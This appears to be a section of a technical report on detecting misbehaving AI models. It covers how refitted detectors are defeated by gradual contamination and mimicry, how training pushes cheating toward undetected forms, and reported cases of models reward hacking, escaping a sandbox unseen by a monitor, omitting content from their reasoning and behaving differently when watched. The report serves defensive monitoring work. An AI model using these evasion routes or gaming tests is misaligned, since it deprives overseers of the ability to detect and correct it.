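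### ANTIDOTE

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, tried to use robust statistics to protect the baseline of a detector for denial-of-service attacks in large computer networks. The detector finds the few directions in which traffic varies most, treats variation along them as normal, and flags any measurement that varies a lot in other directions. Engineers typically refit it every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing the anomalies it detected.

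Because the method finds the directions in which traffic varies most, contaminated traffic can shift those directions. In tests with data from Abilene, an American research network, moderate contamination left the detector performing close to chance. Contaminating the traffic gradually over several weeks raised the share of missed attacks as much as doing it abruptly, and required far less added traffic.

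ANTIDOTE finds directions with a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance. It sets its threshold using a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve, because the measured remainders also had heavier tails. When the training data was contaminated, it missed fewer attacks than the original detector, rejected more of the contaminated data, and protected nearly all routes through the network. The advantage grew with the amount of contamination. On clean data, the two detectors had almost the same rates of misses and false alarms.

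ANTIDOTE is good evidence for robust refitting when misbehaviour is moderately common, but not when it approaches half the pool, because robust statistics can fail well below their breakdown point.

### A baseline refitted every week

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs a week, and misbehaviour grows from 1% to 40% of them in seven weeks. The good outputs centre on 0 and the near-copies on 6, as in the running example. Two detectors start from the same trusted sample and flag anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Engineers freeze one and refit the other each week to all of the previous week's outputs.

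| Week | Anomaly rate | Upper cutoff, refitted | Caught, refitted | Caught, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.0 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 2% | 3.5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 3 | 5% | 4.0 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 4 | 10% | 5.2 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 5 | 20% | 6.7 | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| 6 | 30% | 8.9 | 0 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| 7 | 40% | 10.4 | 0 of 400 | 400 of 400 |

The refitted detector works perfectly for four weeks and then fails completely. An operator who watched only the number of flags would see it rise to 100 and then drop to zero, and might wrongly conclude that someone had fixed the model.

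Removing flagged outputs before refitting works here, because the detector catches the near-copies from the first week and they never enter the baseline. It fails if the misbehaviour starts out mild. Suppose the misbehaving outputs centre on 2.5 for three weeks and then on 3, 3.5, 5 and finally 6, while the anomaly rate grows as before. The refitted detector catches about one of the 1,080 misbehaving outputs, even though engineers remove everything it flags. By week 7 its cutoff has risen to 8.8.

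The frozen detector catches about 950 of the 1,080. It misses nearly all of the first 80, which lie inside its boundary, but catches half of the ones in week 4 and almost all of the later ones.

Most of the damage comes from the growing standard deviation, which widens the boundary. Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed partly because an adversary could otherwise manipulate it. If the engineers in this example refit only the mean and keep the cutoff three units from it, the detector catches about 910. A partly frozen baseline can therefore be nearly as good as a fully frozen one, at least when the misbehaviour moves this quickly.

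### The cost of freezing

A detector with a frozen baseline raises more false alarms as legitimate use changes. If users bring new kinds of question and the good outputs shift by one standard deviation, its false-alarm rate rises from 0.3% to 2.3%. After a shift of two standard deviations, the rate is 16%. Real shifts can be worse, as Chen and colleagues found with harmless requests on new subjects.

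Kloft and Laskov's rule of halting updates when false alarms rise can halt them when they are most needed. If users move to a new subject and the baseline follows, the detector will start to flag the old kind of good output, just as it would if an adversary had shifted the baseline. Someone has to look at the new outputs to find out whether users or an adversary caused the shift.

Engineers can instead refresh the trusted sample with outputs that people have checked. This keeps misbehaviour out as long as the checkers recognise it, but they must check new outputs every time the system's use changes. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. The same delay would give reviewers time to examine a sample before it changes the baseline.

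### Mimicry and training pressure

Neither freezing nor robust statistics helps against mimicry, because both protect the baseline and mimicry doesn't change it. In the first three weeks of the milder example, the misbehaving outputs were already inside the frozen boundary. Comparing the pool with a trusted sample, as in the method of Blanchard and colleagues, could still reveal these outputs because there are many of them, but only if they differ from good outputs in some feature.

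Training can make misbehaviour resemble normal output even when nobody is trying to evade the detector. Suppose a coding model cheats in two ways, and a detector flags 90% of the obvious cheats and 10% of the subtle ones. At first 99% of the cheats are obvious, so the detector catches 89% of all cheating. The developer rewards only unflagged work, and each round of training scales the model's use of each cheat by how often that cheat is rewarded. The ratio of subtle to obvious cheats therefore grows ninefold per round. After three rounds, 88% of the cheats are subtle and the detector catches only 20% of all cheating, so the developer would see fewer flags and could wrongly conclude that the model was cheating less.

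Real training is more complicated than this example, and penalising flagged work may also reduce cheating overall. But the example assumes nothing about the model's goals or knowledge, only that the detector catches two kinds of cheating at different rates.

The same concern applies to monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a promising but possibly fragile way to notice an intent to misbehave, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase a model's control over what it writes there. This finding is about ability and does not show that the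 models had learned to hide misbehaviour. OpenAI also describes its measures as imperfect proxies.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, draws on 25 expert interviews. It reports that existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that later systems may lack. The experts disagreed about whether watching a model's actions, with safeguards such as blocking suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm.

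The institute then tracked those properties in tests of new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the results. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

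Another test is more relevant to detectors that see only outputs. Researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protections, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs.

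These numbers measure what a model can do when asked, not how often it would do so unprompted. They come from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and they exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

An anomaly detector fitted to action logs would have no more information than that monitor had. It might still pick up a different pattern, but the result gives no reason to expect it to do better. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring actions and outputs alone worked far less well than monitoring the reasoning too. If the reasoning becomes less informative, a detector that doesn't use the reasoning isn't directly affected, but its operator loses a good way of discovering what it missed.

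AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. This could affect trusted samples, since people usually collect them under supervision. If a model's good outputs differ between supervised and ordinary use, the detector will raise false alarms on those from ordinary use. A sample that looks entirely good may also provide little evidence of how the model behaves when it infers that no one is monitoring it.

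### What defenders can do

One response is to combine signals that fail in different ways. AISI lists four places to look: a model's activations, its written reasoning, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. If two detectors each miss 20% of misbehaving outputs and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. The second detector adds nothing if it misses the same outputs as the first, and two similar detectors on the same embedding would come close to this. Combining detectors also raises more false alarms, even when the signals are independent, because two detectors that each flag 5% of good outputs will together flag nearly 10%.

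Developers can also keep the detector out of training, but leaving it out of the reward isn't enough. Deleting flagged outputs from the training data, or picking the version of a model that triggers the fewest flags, also selects for outputs the detector misses, though more slowly. Keeping the detector out entirely gives up a signal that could have reduced misbehaviour. A compromise is to train against one detector and reserve a dissimilar one for monitoring. Training then weakens the reserved detector only to the extent that the two miss the same outputs.

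Of the possible responses, a random audit depends least on the detector, because people examine outputs chosen by chance, whatever their anomaly scores. Neither a shifted baseline nor training pressure changes which outputs the reviewers see, and the results can help estimate how much the detector misses. Audits are also more likely to find misbehaviour when it is common. In week 5 of the example, when the refitted detector caught none of the 200 near-copies, a random sample of 20 outputs would have had a 99% chance of including at least one. At an anomaly rate of 1%, the chance would have been 18%.

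An audit still depends on the reviewer recognising bad outputs. Reading only the answer would not expose the model that hid its belief about its user's gender.

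## How often deployed models misbehave and what monitors are used

Published rates of misbehaviour run from fewer than one session in 10,000 to almost every attempt at a task. We can sort them into three rough groups: rare (less than 0.1% of outputs), occasional (0.1% to 10%) and common (above 10%). When misbehaviour is rare, most alarms from even a good detector are false. When it is common, near-copies of one mistake can distort a detector fitted to a mixed pool so much that it misses them, as in the running example.

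### Rates on tests

The highest recent rates come from AI agents working on benchmark tasks. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found cheating in 50% to 96% of attempts by three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks. Unlike AISI's sandbox tests, these benchmarks did not tell the models to misbehave. If an outlier detector were fitted to those attempts, at most half of its data would be honest work.

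The rate depends on what counts as cheating. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognising that the task is part of an evaluation. An agent that notices it is being tested and then solves the problem honestly has done nothing wrong, so a definition that excluded such cases would give a lower rate.

How often a model misbehaves also depends on the testing set-up. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had run on the same testing software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Its estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated those attempts. METR believes the prompts in the testing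 software can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model could cheat at a different rate in another set-up.

### Rates in ordinary use

Most kinds of failure seem to be much less frequent in ordinary conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tracked 19 kinds in ChatGPT, such as fabricated facts, false claims to have finished a task, and disallowed content about self-harm. They estimated how often each occurred for five OpenAI models, using around 200,000 or more real conversations per model. The most common kind was roughly 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest. They do not list the individual rates, but if the rarest was near 0.001%, the lowest rate that a sample of 100,000 can show, the most common was near 10%.

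A language model did the grading, which makes the lowest rates uncertain. If the judge recognises a share r of misbehaving outputs and wrongly flags a share a of good ones, the measured rate is

rπ + a(1 − π).

If the true rate is 0.003% and the judge recognises every case but also flags one good output in 10,000, the measured rate will be 0.013%, more than four times the true rate. With the same judge, a true rate of 5% would be measured as about 5.01%.

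Both Sheahan and Carroll and a related paper use these real-world rates to check a method called deployment simulation, which predicts how often a new model will misbehave:

1. Take a representative sample of real conversations and remove the last reply from each.
2. Let the new model write that reply.
3. Have a judge model grade the replies and count each kind of failure.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) describes most safety tests as unrepresentative and generally recognisable as tests, a weakness that deployment simulation addresses. Carroll reports that predictions from the simulations were informative and better than estimates from conversations chosen to be difficult. In the simulations, models also showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside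 fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

Outside researchers can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were wrong by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. If the method predicts 1%, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.09% to 11%, a range that covers all three groups. It is safer to compare predicted rates between kinds of failure than to rely on any single rate.

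The predictions were worst for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. A few very large misses probably account for much of that difference, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. Most WildChat conversations are short, and few resemble an agent working through a long task. The evidence on real-world rates is therefore weakest for agents, which also misbehave most often in tests.

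The only published figure for agents at work comes from IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). OpenAI's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of its coding agents' sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. That is at most one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions. The rate of misbehaviour may be different, because the alert rate includes the tests and leaves out whatever the monitor missed.

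This table sorts these rates and adds two from the escape-room puzzles described earlier:

| Setting | Counted out of | Rate | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models on agent benchmarks | Attempts at a task | 50% to 96% | Common |
| GPT-4.1 in escape rooms, one kind of reasoning step | Steps of that kind | 58.5% | Common |
| GPT-4.1 in escape rooms, final checks | Steps of that kind | 1.6% | Occasional |
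| ChatGPT, 19 kinds of failure | Conversations | Differs up to 10,000-fold between kinds | Probably rare to occasional |
| OpenAI's coding agents, moderate alerts | Sessions | 0.01% at most | Rare |

The first three rows come from tests and the last two from real use. The models, tasks and definitions of misbehaviour also differ, so the gap between the two groups does not measure how much better models behave outside tests.

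### Rare mistakes with many copies

Misbehaviour can be rare across a model's traffic but common in the outputs a detector is fitted to. Suppose a coding model cheats on 80% of attempts at one kind of task, and that kind of task makes up 0.5% of its traffic. Cheating on those tasks then accounts for only 0.4% of all outputs. But engineers may prefer to fit a separate detector to each kind of task, because outputs within one kind vary less and unusual ones are easier to detect. The detector for this kind of task would be fitted to data in which 80% of outputs involve cheating.

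Even in the full traffic, the number of copies can matter more than their share. At a rate of 0.4%, a million outputs would include 4,000 bad ones. If these are all copies of the same cheat, the local outlier factor with k = 20 and Mahalanobis distance on an embedding of 4,096 numbers would treat them as normal, for the reasons given earlier. An isolation forest could still isolate them quickly if the features distinguish them from good outputs, because its subsamples of 256 outputs would contain one copy on average.

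An operator with a lot of traffic therefore can't assume that a low overall rate makes every anomaly detector safe to use.

### OpenAI's layered monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents consisted mainly of a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to IT Brief UK, the model read an agent's actions and written reasoning after a session ended. It looked for behaviour that conflicted with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules, and it sent suspicious cases to people.

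By October the company had a more elaborate system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides it into four automated layers (activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation) and a human response. The system is meant to let people intervene before an incident gets worse, which isn't always possible when the review happens after the session.

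A hypothetical two-layer example shows why this kind of design is attractive. Suppose that 1,000 of a million outputs misbehave. A fast first layer flags 90% of those and 5% of the good ones, giving 900 real cases and about 50,000 false alarms. A slower reviewer then reads only the flagged outputs, keeps 90% of the real cases and dismisses 95% of the false alarms. That leaves 810 real cases and about 2,500 false alarms, so precision rises from about 2% to 24%, and the reviewer has read only a twentieth of the traffic. However, the second layer can't recover the 100 cases that the first one missed.

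Activation probes suit the first layer because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Goodfire built a probe for cheating from simple artificial examples of code. The researchers took the average activations on one set of examples and subtracted the average on another, which gives a direction

v = mean(activations when cheating) − mean(activations when honest).

The simplest kind of probe scores a new output with activations a as the dot product v · a, which is large if a points the same way as v.

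The researchers checked what the direction represented by looking for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers designing chips to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another was about an image-processing program that hid information it would need later. Neither text was code, which suggests that the direction captures something more general than the examples used to find it. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cheating that language models reading the agents' reasoning had missed, and that the probes also worked well on data outside their training set. Goodfire sells tools for studying the inside of models, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

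A probe of this kind needs labelled examples, so it is supervised. Once trained, it gives an output the same score whether 1% or 96% of the other outputs involve cheating. The main risk is that new misbehaviour may not resemble the examples, as Cooney and colleagues found with models trained to hide a belief.

The model-based reviewer also avoids the problem of common misbehaviour because, like the judges in TRACE, it can flag every session if every session breaks the rules.

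OpenAI evaluates its monitor with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, attempts by testers to defeat it, and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks test the monitor only on misbehaviour that somebody has already noticed or imagined, so an audit of real traffic is needed to measure how much ordinary misbehaviour it misses.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

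Google's system is closer to conventional anomaly detection. *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a product that Google released in private preview in September 2026 for companies that run agents on its cloud platform. A lightweight first pass scans all of an agent's traffic and flags statistically unusual sessions, which a language model then examines in depth.

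The system looks for misuse of tools, unauthorised use of identities and privileges, failures that spread or repeat (such as endless loops), and agents that abandon their assigned role. Each finding has a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions. Google also plans to let customers define anomalies for their own business in plain language, combine them with fixed rules, and test the result on past traffic.

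Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that looks up a shop's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The agent makes no errors and breaks no explicit policy, but the pattern is unusual. The user could be checking stock or trying to copy the company's data. A statistical test can flag the session but can't distinguish between these explanations, so it makes sense to have a language model look at what the user asked for.

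The language model in the second pass can compare a session with the agent's instructions and declared role, while the first pass compares it with a statistical picture of normal traffic. If the system builds that picture from the same recent traffic it is screening, rather than from a period that people have checked, an agent that misuses a tool in a third of its sessions may look normal.

In that case, a better language model would not help, because it receives only the outputs that the first pass flags. If the first pass flags 90% of scattered faults but only 5% of a fault that makes up a third of the traffic, even a perfect reviewer would catch only 5% of that common fault. A fixed rule, such as a limit on repeated calls, would not have this weakness.

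### How much of this is unsupervised

In the two companies' systems, only Google's first pass is clearly unsupervised anomaly detection in the strict sense. The probes need labels, and the language model reviewers rely on rules and prior knowledge.

OpenAI's alignment blog describes another method, which is unsupervised in a looser sense. It uses reasoning models to find failures that nobody has thought to look for. The models search real conversations for signs in the user's reactions that a reply did not help, then identify what went wrong. OpenAI says this can reveal problems that the users themselves are unaware of.

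This method doesn't require a list of known failures or depend on failures being rare. If 1,000 users react badly to the same mistake, each reaction is evidence of the mistake, whereas a density detector could classify 1,000 similar outputs as normal. But the method works only if users react. A user who believes a false answer may show no sign of a problem, and an agent that works alone for hours gets no reactions until someone reads the result.

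### Estimating misses with a random audit

No monitor can measure its own misses. To estimate them, an operator can draw a random sample of unflagged outputs and have people read them. If a monitor leaves U outputs unflagged, and reviewers read m of these and find k that misbehave, the estimated number of misses is

U · k/m.

Suppose a monitor screens 100,000 outputs and flags 2,000. Reviewers read all the flagged outputs and confirm that 1,500 misbehave. They also read 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged outputs and find that 10 misbehave. The estimated number of misses is 98,000 × 10/1,000 = 980. The total is therefore about 2,480 misbehaving outputs, which gives an anomaly rate of 2.5% and a recall of 60%. Counting only the confirmed flags would give a rate of 1.5%.

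The estimate is rough because it rests on only ten cases. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged outputs that misbehave runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so recall could be anywhere from 46% to 76%. Reading four times as many outputs would roughly halve the width of the interval for that share.

When reviewers find nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit. If a share π of the outputs misbehave, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives

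π ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If reviewers find no cases in 3,000 outputs, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. One case would raise the limit to 0.16%, and five cases would raise it to 0.35%. The limit applies to whatever the operator sampled, so an audit of unflagged outputs limits the misses and not the total rate.

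Sheahan and Carroll use the same calculation in reverse. If a failure occurs in 0.003% of conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of including it at least once. People could hardly read that many conversations, which is one reason to use a language model as the judge.

The limit does not depend on the amount of traffic. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. A random sample of 3,000 would have estimated the overall rate as precisely in that collection as in one of 100,000. But it would have been of little use for finding the individual cases, and at a rate of 0.1% there would be 481,000 of them. An operator worried about a single catastrophic action needs much stronger evidence than a low average.

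Three things can make the true limit higher than 3/n.

If reviewers recognise only a share s of misbehaving outputs, the limit becomes 3/(ns). For reviewers who recognise half of them, the limit after reading 3,000 outputs is 0.2%. If they can't recognise the misbehaviour at all, the audit gives no limit. Using the monitor's own language model as the reviewer has a similar effect, because it is likely to accept the same outputs again.

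The outputs may not be independent. If an agent tends to misbehave either throughout a session or not at all, 3,000 outputs from 30 long sessions are closer to a sample of 30 than to 3,000 outputs drawn separately from all traffic, and finding no misbehaviour would only suggest a rate below about 10%.

The average rate can also be low when the rate in one part of the traffic is high. A task that makes up 1% of the traffic contributes about 30 of the 3,000 outputs, so the limit for that task is again about 10%. Operators who suspect a particular kind of task should sample it separately and weight the results by each task's share of the traffic to get the overall rate.

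Auditing a random sample of outputs is most effective when misbehaviour is common, because the sample is then more likely to include it. This is also when a detector fitted to a mix of normal and misbehaving outputs is least reliable.

### Thresholds with a controlled false-alarm rate

Audits estimate what a monitor misses. Operators also need to control how often it interrupts good outputs, which depends on the threshold for flagging an output. Guessing the share of anomalies in a pool is a poor way to set that threshold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set the threshold using examples that people or a trusted grader have already labelled.

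Their monitor checks an output as the model produces it. After each step, a separate verifier gives the probability that the output so far is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold λ. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm at any step. It is measured over whole outputs because each additional step is another chance for a false alarm. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of safe outputs would trigger at least one.

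The simpler of their two procedures chooses the highest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

Here n is the number of safe examples, R(λ) is the share of them that would trigger an alarm, and ε is the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept. With 1,000 safe examples and a 5% limit, the threshold may cause at most 49 false alarms. Meeting a 5% limit requires at least 19 safe examples, and meeting a 0.1% limit requires at least 999.

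The first procedure keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the limit. The second, more cautious procedure calculates an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and requires that bound to stay below ε, so the limit holds with a probability the operator chooses. It sets a lower threshold, which catches fewer unsafe outputs.

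Neither procedure requires the anomaly rate, because the false-alarm rate is calculated only from safe outputs. In the experiments on mathematics problems, about 10% of Claude Haiku 4.5's solutions were wrong, compared with about 74% of the older Mistral 7B's. Both procedures kept false alarms within their limits for both models. A more complicated method, which accumulates statistical evidence from step to step, exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. The more complicated methods sometimes caught more wrong solutions, but they caught them later. The simple thresholds raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution, on average.

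Controlling false alarms doesn't make the verifier better at recognising bad outputs. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors that used a model trained to check each step of a solution caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while those that used Mistral's own word probabilities caught about half. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, monitors that used the general-purpose safety classifier Llama Guard never caught more than 80% of the unsafe conversations. Those that used a verifier trained for the specific task, on a different data set, caught nearly all of them.

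The guarantee also requires the labelled examples to follow the same distribution as the deployed model's outputs. If users raise new subjects, the false-alarm rate can exceed the limit, as it can for a detector with a frozen baseline.

Mislabelled examples cause the opposite problem. Suppose an operator applies the first procedure to the running example, with distance from the good outputs as the score and a 5% limit. Of the operator's 1,000 supposedly safe outputs, 100 are near-copies of the mistake, and these have the highest scores. The threshold can flag at most 49 of the 1,000, so it falls in the middle of the near-copies' scores, and the monitor catches only about half of all new copies. If 400 of the 1,000 were near-copies, it would catch about 12%. With only 20, it would still catch all new copies, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.
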